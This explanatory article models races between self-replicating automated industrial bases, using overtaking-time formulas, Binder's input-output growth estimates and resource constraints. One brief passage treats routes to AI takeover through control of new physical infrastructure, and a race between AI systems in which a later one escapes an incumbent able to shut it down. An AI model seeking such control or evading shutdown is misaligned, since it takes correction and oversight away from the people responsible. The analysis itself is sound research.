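# Doubling-time races between self-replicating automated industrial bases

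## What is a doubling-time race, and how long does overtaking take?

An industrial base is everything one side controls that goes into making physical goods: its mines, power plants, factories, machines and robots, and the computers that direct them. Every industrial base today also needs human workers, who can't be manufactured. If machines could do all the work, a base could make more of every part of itself, including the machines that replace the workers. The larger base could then make still more, so it would grow by repeated doubling. A doubling-time race is a contest between two such bases, one of which starts larger while the other doubles faster.

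If both bases keep doubling at a steady rate, the one with the shorter doubling time eventually overtakes the larger one. This could take three years or sixty, depending on the ratio of their starting sizes and their doubling times, and the owners of the larger base might act before then.

An industrial base is self-replicating if, as a whole, it can produce more of all its parts without human labour. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect a large array of machines, spread over a set of factories, to make parts for one another so that the array can reproduce itself. They doubt that individual robots will copy themselves.

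The size of a base is the amount of productive equipment in it or, so long as the mix of equipment stays the same, the amount it can produce in a year. Its doubling time, D, is the time its size takes to double. Economists more often use the growth rate, g, which here means the continuous yearly rate and equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by D in years. A base that doubles every year has a growth rate of 0.693, and one that doubles every six months has a rate of 1.386. The first rate is below 1, even though the base grows by 100 per cent over the year, because growth compounds within the year.

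The incumbent (L) is the side that starts with the larger base, and the challenger (S) is the side that starts with the smaller one. The size ratio, R, is the incumbent's size divided by the challenger's. When both double at the same pace, R stays constant. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses the United States and Britain as an example. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same exponential rate, American output stays eight times as large. The absolute gap still widens, from 7 times Britain's initial output to 14 times after one doubling.

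In recent history countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and at that pace a race of this kind would outlast most governments. The subject has become less remote because of estimates such as that of Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, who calculates that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double its output about once a year. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.)

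### Why output bears on military power

Nick Bostrom calls the largest possible prize a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined in 2014 as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable" an actor "to achieve complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this standard depends on the rivals of the time, so a technology good enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

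Catching up in industrial size is a much weaker condition than that, but it still matters a lot because weapons are physical goods. Binder measures growth in physical output rather than GDP because, he argues, prices would collapse once machines made everything, including more machines, while military strength would still depend on how much gets built.

The Second World War gives some support to this view, although the economically weaker side came close to winning before output decided the war. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) divides the war into two periods. Until the end of 1941, or some way into 1942, Germany and Japan used surprise, speed and skill to inflict overwhelming defeats on a richer coalition. After that the war became one of attrition, and the Allies won because they could replace their losses and build up greater numbers. From 1942 to 1944, Allied factories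 outproduced those of the Axis by at least five to two in every broad category of ground and air munitions, and by five to one in tanks.

Stocks of modern weapons run down even faster relative to production. In a 39-day campaign against Iran in 2026, American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, which is over five years' output at the recent rate of under 200 a year. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), projects that the stock will recover in late 2030 and concludes that the obstacle is now the time it takes to expand production rather than money. A companion CSIS piece, *Reindustrialization and Great Power Competition*, adds that rivals watch these rates too. An adversary who knows that stocks are low and production is slow can plan to withstand the first attacks and win later.

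*The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, had earlier applied the same reasoning to automated industry. It argues that the side with rapidly multiplying robot factories could dominate by sheer quantity, with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The essay's growth rates are tens of per cent a year, well short of a yearly doubling.

### Who might race

The most natural pair of competitors is two states. In 2024, according to Vision of Humanity, Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots and American ones 32,200, a ratio of about nine to one. This suggests that a tenfold gap between great powers is a reasonable case to work with, though the ratio doesn't measure R for the two countries, because robots are only one component of an industrial base and a year's installations are not a stock. Automation would also increase the number of possible challengers.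 Binder argues that once labour stops being a constraint, many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base, and that a state with few people and an automated base could field far more firepower than a populous state without one.

A company would start much further behind. Forethought imagines a leading AI company that has acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before its competitors catch up in AI. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. Nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion, so the company would have to double its capital every month to overtake the rest of the world in that time. Forethought would bet against that immediately after AGI, when it expects doublings to take about a year, but in a later addition to the piece it gives a higher chance if AI has first rapidly improved its own software. This calculation assumes that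 the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow. If that capital doubled once a year, it would reach about $670 trillion after nine months, and the company would need nearly two more weeks to catch up.

The third pairing is between AI systems. Davidson and Hadshar observe that many routes to an AI takeover go through AI control of new physical infrastructure. If one system already ran most of industry and a later one found a faster way to build factories, the later system would be in much the same position as the company. It would be small and growing fast, but the incumbent could shut it down.

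In a guest passage in Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that large groups usually overtake small ones, even when the small group has better technology. The rest of the world still does more research in total, and the small group normally sells or leases its inventions, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That is a little over 13 doublings, which would take about 13 years at one doubling a year if the rest of the world did not grow. Christiano is less doubtful about states. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) quotes him as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take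 less and less time as progress accelerates.

### The overtaking time

The overtaking time is the time until the challenger's base equals the incumbent's if nobody attacks. For steady growth it takes a few lines to derive. Let the challenger's starting size be 1, so that the incumbent's is R. After t years the challenger has doubled t/D_S times and the incumbent t/D_L times, and their sizes are:

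challenger = 2^(t/D_S)

incumbent = R × 2^(t/D_L)

At the moment of overtaking the two are equal. Taking logarithms to base 2 of both sides gives

t/D_S = log2(R) + t/D_L

and solving for t gives

**overtaking time = log2(R) × D_S × D_L / (D_L − D_S)**

The logarithm, log2(R), is the number of doublings that separate the two sides at the start. A ten-to-one lead is 3.32 doublings. The rest of the formula is the time the challenger needs to gain one doubling on the incumbent. If the challenger doubles every six months and the incumbent doubles every year, the challenger gains one doubling a year and closes a ten-to-one gap in 3.32 years. If the two doubling times are equal, the challenger never catches up. In terms of growth rates, the overtaking time is ln(R) / (g_S − g_L).

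The four cases below illustrate the formula and do not forecast any actual race. The growth studies supply plausible doubling times, but not these cases.

| Size ratio (R) | Challenger's doubling time (years) | Incumbent's doubling time (years) | Overtaking time (years) | Incumbent's growth by then | Challenger's growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.3 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
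| 10 | 1 | 2 | 6.6 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 6.6 | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 13.3 | 10,000-fold | 100,000-fold |

In the top row, the incumbent starts at 10 and the challenger at 1. After one year they stand at 20 and 4, then at 40 and 16, then at 80 and 64, and at the end of the fourth year at 160 and 256. The challenger looks far behind for most of the race, and then the position reverses within about a year. If both doubling times are twice as long, as in the second row, the same sequence takes twice as long.

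In the top row, making the incumbent a hundred times larger than the challenger, instead of ten, adds 3.3 years to the overtaking time. A thousandfold advantage would take ten years to overcome. Each tenfold increase in the incumbent's advantage adds the same delay because the overtaking time depends on the logarithm of the size ratio, R. This reduces the effect of measurement errors, which is useful because nobody knows how to measure an industrial base precisely. Forethought concedes that its own models treat output as a single number, although a real economy needs roads, chip-making machines, solar panels and robots all at once. With doubling times of six months and a year, an estimate of R that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the overtaking time by just one year.

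Errors in the doubling times change the overtaking time far more. In the last row, the challenger doubles in 0.8 years and the incumbent in one, so the challenger draws level after about 13 years. If the challenger's true doubling time were 0.7 years, it would need only 7.8 years. At 0.9 it would need 30, and at 0.95 it would need 63. No present estimate could resolve the five-week difference between doubling times of 0.8 and 0.9 years.

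There is also reason to doubt the 13.3-year figure. It assumes that growth rates stay fixed while the incumbent doubles about 13 times, growing 10,000-fold, and the challenger doubles nearly 17 times. Binder expects the assumption of fixed technology to fail within a few doublings, because AI systems would by then vastly outnumber human minds and would have changed how production works. A modest advantage in doubling time therefore probably does not give the challenger a win in year 13, since the conditions of the race would change long before then.

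A country can grow faster than a rival with equally good machines by reinvesting more of its output. Binder's technical study, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, considers two countries of equal size whose economies could each grow at a rate of 0.80 per year, a doubling time of about ten months. One reinvests everything it makes and the other only half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. If the first country instead started at a tenth of the second's size, the formula implies that it would catch up after about 5.8 years.

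Reaching parity also doesn't make the challenger dominant. If growth rates stay steady, the challenger takes as long to reverse the original size ratio after parity as it took to reach parity. In the top row, it is equal in size at 3.3 years and ten times larger at 6.6 years.

### What a head start is worth

Binder notes that if production doubles every year, a side that starts doubling two years earlier has four times the production. More generally, a head start of H years multiplies relative size by 2^(H/D), where D is the doubling time in years. A two-year head start therefore multiplies relative size by 16 if doublings take six months, but increases it by only about 5 per cent at the historical pace of one doubling in 30 years.

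A size advantage can also be converted into a lead in time. An incumbent that is ten times larger and doubles every year is 3.3 years ahead, because a challenger growing at the same rate would take that long to reach the incumbent's present size. A head start can therefore substitute for a faster doubling time. If a small state automated its industry 3.3 years before a state ten times its size, and doubled yearly while the larger one stood still, the two would be the same size when the larger one began, even with identical doubling times.

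Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, made a similar argument about technology in general. He thought a 30-year lead during the industrial era would have let one power take over the world. If the future resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 years, or even 0.3, should then be enough. He later withdrew part of the argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in clock time. He illustrates the difference with two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches the top three seconds after the first. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars alike, which represents discoveries that rivals share, the lead in seconds shrinks.

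If two industrial bases both double steadily every year and one is two years ahead, the leader has 4 units when its rival has 1. Four years later, it has 64 and its rival has 16. The difference has grown from 3 units to 48, but the four-to-one ratio and the two-year lead remain the same. A head start therefore keeps its proportional value as long as the rival doubles no faster, but it does not grow by itself. If the leader keeps doubling yearly, a challenger that doubles every six months catches up in two years, and one that doubles every 0.8 years catches up in eight.

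These calculations take the two doubling times as given. Whether any industrial base could double in a year, let alone six months, depends on how long real factories and power plants take to produce their own replacements. The difference in doubling times would also have to last until the challenger overtook the incumbent, and the incumbent would have a strong incentive to copy whatever made the challenger faster. The incumbent might also attack before it is overtaken. In the quickest of the four cases, it is still five times the challenger's size after one year and two and a half times after two.

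## How fast could a fully automated economy double with today's methods?

American industry could double in roughly a year if machines did all the work, or in closer to two years if it also stopped using fossil fuels or sent much of its output to consumers. These are estimates, because no fully automated industrial base exists to measure. They are calculated from government records of what each industry buys from the others and how much equipment it owns.

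### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

An input-output table shows what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In an example from the encyclopaedia article *Input–Output Analysis*, farms grow 100 bushels of wheat in a year. They use 25 bushels, manufacturers take 20 and households take 55. The manufacturers make 50 yards of cloth, so each yard takes 0.4 bushels of wheat. In his Nobel lecture, *Structure of the World Economy*, Leontief (1973) likened such ratios to "cooking recipes". A national table lists these ratios for several hundred industries, mostly in dollars.

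These recipes cover only what an industry uses up. How fast industry can grow also depends on how much equipment each industry must own to produce a given output and how quickly that equipment wears out.

A toy economy with two industries, steel and machines, is enough to show the calculation. The machines include robots, so there are no human workers. The numbers are invented:

- One machine in a steelworks makes 4 tonnes of steel a year.
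- One machine in a machine works builds 2 new machines a year, and each new machine takes 3 tonnes of steel.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Building one new machine a year takes half a machine in the machine works and three-quarters of a machine in the steelworks, or 1.25 machines in total. A stock of 100 machines can therefore build 80 more in a year, with 40 doing the building and 60 making the 240 tonnes of steel. Ten wear out in that year, so the stock grows by 70, a growth rate of 0.70 a year and a doubling time of 0.99 years.

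The same result follows from two equations. Let s be the yearly output of steel, m the yearly output of machines and g the growth rate. All the steel goes into machines, and every new machine either replaces a worn-out one or adds to the stock:

s = 3m

m = (g + 0.1) × (0.25s + 0.5m)

Putting the first equation into the second gives 1 = (g + 0.1) × 1.25, so g = 0.70.

The economy reaches this rate only if it divides its machines correctly between the steelworks and the machine works. With 20 in the steelworks and 80 in the machine works, it would have enough steel for only 27 new machines a year, and after wear the stock would at first grow by 17 per cent a year. Labour matters even more, because if each machine needed a human operator, the stock could not outgrow the number of operators, however good the machines were. Binder gives this as the main reason existing economies grow so slowly.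 Nobody would be available to staff extra factories, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

The mathematician John von Neumann solved the problem for any number of goods and production methods, in work he first presented at Princeton in 1932. *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (reprinted in 1971) starts from the observation that industries make goods "in the first place from each other". Von Neumann described each production process by the goods that go in and the goods that come out a period later. He then looked for the intensities at which to run the processes so that, for every good, total output is at least α times total input. In matrix notation the condition is Bx ≥ αAx, where A holds the inputs, B the outputs and x the intensities. The largest possible α gives the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate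 at which an economy with given production methods can grow if it reinvests all its output.

QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* gives two conditions under which a maximum growth rate exists. Each good the economy uses must come from at least one of its own processes, as in any self-replicating base, and no process may make something from nothing.

*The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium* (Zalai, 2003) lists von Neumann's other severe assumptions: no technical progress, no consumption beyond the necessities of life, and natural resources and labour that can expand without limit. Zalai quotes the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who admired the mathematics but called the work "a paper that is not very good economics". Labour has been limited in every economy so far, but full automation would remove that limit, which is why a model from the 1930s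 has become useful for this question. Natural resources would still be limited.

### Binder's calculation for the United States

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applies the model to American data. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes tables covering 402 industries, most recently for 2017, and he keeps the 398 whose product and industry categories match. He adds the equipment and buildings that each industry owns, worth about $27 trillion, and then public roads, water systems and power utilities, which bring the total to about $34 trillion. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value each year, while structures lose 2 to 4 per cent.

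The yearly output of each product must then cover what industries use up, what replaces worn-out capital, and what adds to the stock of capital. In symbols,

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x is the list of sector outputs. A gives the amount of each product that a dollar of each sector's output uses up, D the amount that replaces worn-out capital, and K the amount that must stand ready as capital. The steel and machine equations are a small case of this one. A standard theorem about matrices guarantees that a single growth rate, g, goes with positive output in every sector, and that rate is the maximum.

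If labour costs nothing and plants run as they do now, g is 0.61 a year and the economy doubles in 1.1 years.

Binder adds robots and computers as two more sectors to account for their cost. He assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and works around the clock, replacing about four workers who each cost $70,000 a year. The economy then needs about 10 cents' worth of robots for every dollar of physical labour they replace each year. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces 130 workers, so the economy also needs about 5 cents' worth of servers for every dollar of labour of any kind replaced each year. These costs lower the growth rate only from 0.61 to 0.56.

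The result is more sensitive to the cost of automation than this suggests. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing, growth falls to 0.33 and the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. Binder's later essay describes the effect of a tenfold increase as insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. The computing requirement is also very uncertain, because it comes from an estimate of the human brain's processing power whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. A tenfold test covers only part of that range.

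Running factories for longer raises the growth rate. Most plants stand idle for much of the week, and a plant that doubles its hours gets twice the output from the same equipment. The US Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they could produce in a national emergency, working day and night with normal stops for maintenance. At that level the growth rate, with robots and computers included, is 0.79. If every plant ran all 168 hours of the week, it would be 1.26. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two, since machines can do maintenance faster than human crews, but tools still wear out and equipment needs to cool.

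The table follows the calculation step by step, with each row adding to the one above it.

| Growth rate per year | Current operation | Full production on existing shifts | Emergency operation | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
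| With construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With lags included but no consumption, the economy doubles in 1.2 years under emergency operation and in about nine months at 168 hours a week.

The growth rates for high utilization may be too high, because Binder assumes that machines wear out at the same yearly rate however hard they work. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would fall by about 0.025 under emergency operation and by 0.09 at 168 hours a week. Official depreciation figures may also make the estimates too low, because they include obsolescence, which would not occur if technology were frozen. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* argues that rapid progress would increase this loss, because each new model reduces the value of older ones. The loss affects physical output less than it affects investors, since an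 outdated robot can still lay bricks or assemble missiles.

A more serious weakness is that the capital data are broken down into only about 70 industry groups. Each of the 398 sectors gets its group's average, which could hide a bottleneck in one product, such as the most advanced chips.

The growth rate also applies to an economy with a very different composition from today's. Machinery would rise from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent of output, construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. Leontief's method has a good record in less extreme conditions. According to Binder, Leontief projected in 1945 what American steel requirements would be in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. But nobody has tested the method on an economy whose machinery share rises about sixteenfold. Rebuilding an existing economy in these proportions would itself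 take several years.

### Construction lags and consumption

A construction lag is the delay between committing materials to a factory or machine and its first useful output. Suppose each new machine in the steel and machine economy takes three months to transport and install. The machines that enter service today left the factory three months ago, when output was about 14 per cent smaller. The growth rate g must now satisfy g + 0.1 = 0.8 × e^(−0.25g), so it falls from 0.70 to 0.59. The same delay would barely change the growth rate of an economy that doubled every 30 years.

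Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time, and six months corresponds to a building that takes a year. This is within the range of current practice, since most factories take one to two years and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. If every structure took two years, the growth rate under emergency operation would fall only modestly, from 0.66 to about 0.59, before any allowance for costlier mining.

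Consumption makes a larger difference. Economists often model the choice between consuming and reinvesting with a formula due to Frank Ramsey:

chosen growth rate = (r − ρ) / η

Here r is the return on reinvestment, which in this case is the von Neumann growth rate. The discount rate, ρ, measures how much less people value future consumption because it comes later, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2. When ρ is small, the economy reinvests nearly everything if η is 1 and about half if η is 2. With Binder's illustrative values, the economy doubles in 2.2 years under emergency operation and in 1.2 years at 168 hours a week.

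If an incumbent consumed enough to grow at only 0.32 per year, a challenger that reinvested everything and grew at 0.59 would close a tenfold gap in about 8.5 years. Binder expects competition to push both towards reinvestment. That seems likely once they recognise that they are in a race, though an incumbent that feels safe has less reason to ask its citizens to consume less.

### Minerals, fuel and electricity

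Rapid growth would force miners into poorer deposits, where each tonne of metal takes more equipment to extract. Copper is the most constraining of the bulk metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy's stock of equipment would mean mining about as much again as in all of history. The average ore was about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 per cent now. Binder estimates that the marginal ore would fall to 0.37 per cent if the economy doubled in size and to 0.15 per cent if it grew tenfold, at which point mining a tonne of copper would take 3.3 times as much equipment as today. At around 0.1 per cent, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and the energy needed to extract it rises by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

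Two facts make this less of a problem. Aluminium, which is abundant, can replace copper in most electrical uses: an aluminium cable that carries the same current is thicker but weighs half as much. And a fast-growing economy mostly needs steel, for which even a tenfold expansion would raise mining's equipment needs by at most 40 per cent. Binder finds that poorer ores lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. Some specialised materials would become much more expensive, including dysprosium, a rare earth element used in heat-resistant motor magnets. The available substitutes for those magnets perform far worse.

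Oil is a harder limit. The world has extracted 1,572 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Binder estimates that building a world economy twice the present size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and one five times the present size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. The larger economy would need more oil than remains, so it is impossible with present production methods. Natural gas would last until the economy had grown about eight- to tenfold. Coal would last longer, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

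A race could reach the oil limit before either side won. If a challenger doubles every six months and an incumbent that starts ten times larger doubles every year, each will be ten times the incumbent's original size when the challenger catches up. If the incumbent started with a quarter of the world's present industry, the two together would then be five times the size of all present industry.

The alternative is to electrify, which slows growth somewhat because solar farms, batteries and nuclear plants need more capital for the same amount of energy. Under emergency operation, with equipment at projected 2030 prices, Binder obtains a growth rate of 0.45 per year (doubling in 1.5 years) for an economy running on solar power with four hours of battery storage and 0.50 (1.4 years) for one running on nuclear power, compared with 0.79 for today's mix of fuels. Four hours of storage does not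 last through a night, so an economy running only on solar power would need more batteries and would grow more slowly than the 0.45 estimate.

These figures weaken the headline estimate of 1.2 years, which is best read as the doubling time of an economy that still burns fossil fuels. To account for both depletion and the replacement of fossil fuels, Binder doubles the capital that mining needs, which lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70. His separate model of electrification lowers it to 0.45 or 0.50, even without construction lags. If lags then reduced the electrified economy's growth rate by the same proportion, the economy would double in roughly 1.7 to 1.8 years. This agrees with Binder's later essay, which estimates that an economy without fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one.

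### Other countries

American industry does not appear unusual. Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 sectors. The average growth rate, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, is 0.54, a doubling time of 1.3 years. Germany is slowest at 0.39 and France fastest at 0.68. The coarser tables also give 0.54 for America, about 11 per cent below the 0.61 from the detailed tables, so they probably understate growth elsewhere too.

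It would be unwise to take these rates literally, because accounting differences can easily outweigh engineering differences. Ireland's rate is 1.14 because multinational companies book profits there, and Britain's is 0.92 because of faulty capital data. If the rates were accurate, a fully automated France would close a tenfold gap with a fully automated Germany in about eight years. The list also omits China, which has more industrial robots than any other country and would be the most important case.

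### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar figure in 2025 with much simpler arithmetic. They look at how long a factory takes to produce goods worth as much as the factory. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years.

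They think round-the-clock operation would more than make up for the cost of replacing human workers. Better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and they settle on an adjusted figure of about a year or less. The ratio covers only manufacturers, not the mines and power plants that supply them. Binder's tables include those suppliers, and he reaches about a year without assuming any gain from better management.

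They also calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the productivity would earn $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gets six months from a similar calculation and adds that outside investment could make the number of robots grow even faster. This is true of robots as a product, but it cannot be true of an entire industrial base, because there is no larger economy outside it to invest in it.

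Davidson and Hadshar explain why five months is too short. The price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots must double every year, each factory must pay for itself in one year, and that part of the price rises tenfold. Building factories in weeks would add further costs. They judge that these extra costs become small at a doubling time of about two years, and then shorten the estimate because AI would replace the human cognitive labour used to make robots. The result is again about a year or less, though they give this method less weight.

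The agreement with Binder is encouraging but should not count as independent confirmation. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the factory calculation, and Arnscheidt also worked on the project that Binder's study grew out of. Davidson and Hadshar call their own work a rough research note, and its conclusions vary from robots doubling in something like a year in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

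### The dispute over full automation

Many economists expect far less from AI. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, forecast in 2024 that it would add about 1 per cent to American GDP over a decade. Binder objects that this forecast essentially freezes AI at its 2023 abilities. The two figures are not directly comparable, since Acemoglu's concerns partial automation with early systems and the other concerns an economy without human workers. Binder accepts that full automation may never happen, but he argues that anyone who predicts slow growth is making a prediction about technology, because the physical capacity for rapid growth already exists.

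The most developed case for slow growth is that "weak links" hold back output. If a firm automates the design of a building but not its construction, the builders still set the pace, however cheap designs become. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build such bottlenecks into a model of the American economy. As quoted in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), they project output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Jones illustrates the effect of bottlenecks with a calculation reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by just 19 per cent.

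In that calculation, people still do the physical work, so the disagreement with Binder is largely about robots. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a machine, and that the hardware is already good enough, because operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Davidson and Hadshar also expect full automation to be feasible, but later for physical tasks than for cognitive ones, because physical tasks are more varied and there is much less data on how people do them.

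Some tasks might be impossible to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. He thinks someone would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

A challenger that can grow twentyfold might still fail to overtake a larger incumbent. Suppose the challenger starts at size 1 and the incumbent at size 10, each has workers in proportion to its size, and both still need people for one task in twenty. The challenger can then reach a size of 20 and the incumbent 200. If the challenger doubles every six months and the incumbent every year, the challenger runs out of workers after about 2.2 years, more than a year before it would have overtaken the incumbent. Unless the challenger then automates the remaining tasks or finds workers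 elsewhere, the ten-to-one ratio returns once the incumbent reaches its own limit. Needing people for a small share of tasks would therefore protect a populous incumbent far more than the effect on the incumbent's own growth suggests.

There may also be bottlenecks that nobody has identified. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds that standard models predict accelerating growth once AI replaces labour and contributes to new technology, but says that other constraints may have shaped past growth. Input-output tables might not reveal such bottlenecks, because no country has ever fully automated its industry.

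Even a perfect calculation of the maximum speed would not show whether anyone will approach it. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the EA Forum wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is a fair criticism of the tables, which don't cover what governments will permit or owners will choose to build. On likelihood, Binder argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be enormously profitable, so a ban would have to hold in every country at once, which he doubts is possible.

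If the ban held only in the larger country, a challenger that doubled every 1.2 years would catch up in about four years, assuming the larger country began at ten times the challenger's size and had stopped growing.

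## How long would an existing economy take to reach that speed?

A country that automated all its work would not immediately start doubling its economy every year, because it would have the wrong kinds of capital. Most American capital is in houses, offices, shops and hospitals, while rapid growth needs machine tools, metals and construction. Estimates for the United States suggest that energy output would take about four years to double and roughly two more to double again.

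In the toy economy of steelworks and machine works, the delay comes from machines that can make only consumer goods. Suppose 80 of its 100 machines are of this kind. The other 20, split correctly between steel and machine-building, build 16 new machines a year. At first, ten machines a year wear out, so the total grows by only 6 a year, although the technology is the same as in the version that doubled in 0.99 years. If consumption stays level and every additional machine goes into steel or machine-building, the stock takes 3.6 years to double. The second doubling takes 1.5 years and the third 1.2.

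### A small automated sector inside an ordinary economy

Binder estimates the length of this start-up phase in *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, starting with a model simple enough to solve by hand. In this model, investors set up a fully automated sector of robots and factories that make more robots and factories. Each year they invest a fixed share of national output in it, and the sector reinvests everything it makes.

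Let K be the sector's capital, Y the yearly output of the existing economy, s the share diverted and g the von Neumann growth rate. The sector's capital grows through its own reinvestment and through the contribution from outside:

dK/dt = gK + sY

If the sector starts from nothing and Y stays constant, the solution is

K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If each dollar of yearly output requires c dollars of capital, this happens when K equals cY. Putting that into the solution gives

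**time to double = ln(1 + gc/s) / g**

American private investment is about 18 per cent of GDP, and about 13 per cent of GDP goes into physical capital such as structures, equipment and housing. Binder takes 13 per cent as a rough upper limit for s, because the rest of the economy makes consumer goods and services that an automated sector could not use. Total output doubles in about five years if s is 13 per cent, and in about twelve years if s is 0.1 per cent.

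Cutting the funding by a factor of 130 therefore adds only seven years. The share appears inside a logarithm, because outside money matters only until the sector can supply most of its own investment. The growth rate matters much more. If capital is worth three years of output and investors divert 13 per cent, the formula gives 6.9 years for a growth rate of 0.3, 4.5 years for 0.6 and 2.8 years for 1.2.

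The model also implies, though Binder does not say so, that a country in a race can make up for a small economy by diverting more of it, because the size of the automated sector depends on s multiplied by Y. If a challenger has a tenth of the incumbent's output but diverts 10 per cent of it while the incumbent diverts 1 per cent, the two build equally large automated sectors. After a decade or so, those sectors would be much larger than both old economies, and the original tenfold gap in output would have almost disappeared.

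The model is too favorable to the challenger in assuming that investors can buy machine tools at a fixed price, since an ordinary economy is short of them. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would at first make physical goods more expensive. Factories might even hire more people during the boom.

### The start-up phase, industry by industry

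Binder's fuller model drops the separate automated sector and follows 71 American industries, because using the 398 from the maximum growth rate calculation would be impractically slow. The equipment an industry owns limits what it can produce. At every moment, an imaginary planner decides how much of that equipment to use and which industries to expand. Consumption and foreign trade stay at today's levels.

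The planner needs a goal, but the answer mostly doesn't depend heavily on whether that goal is electricity, shoes or missiles. The reason is the turnpike theorem, which Binder traces to the economists Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow in 1958. Someone driving between two distant towns usually does best to take the motorway for most of the trip, even if it lies out of the way. For a growing economy, the motorway is the mix of industries that expands fastest. A planner who wants as many shoes as possible in twenty years should first build machinery, metalworks and power plants, let them multiply, and switch to shoe factories near the end. The theorem holds only over long periods, so a country that expects to need missiles within two years may do better to build missiles from the start.

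The economy's industries double at different times. Machinery and metals double within months because they start out so small, and construction takes somewhat longer. Energy is the slowest of the important industries because it is already a large part of the economy, which leaves little slack to redirect, and because power plants need a lot of capital. Binder uses the output of utilities as the best single measure of progress, since every other industry needs energy.

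| Years until energy output reaches | Free labour | With robots and computers | With robots and computers, plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's level | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| Doubling time at the maximum growth rate | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

By the third doubling, the economy has nearly reached its maximum speed. Paying for robots and computers delays it only slightly, but running plants day and night nearly halves the time the first doubling takes. With plants running day and night, the modeled economy has more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth.

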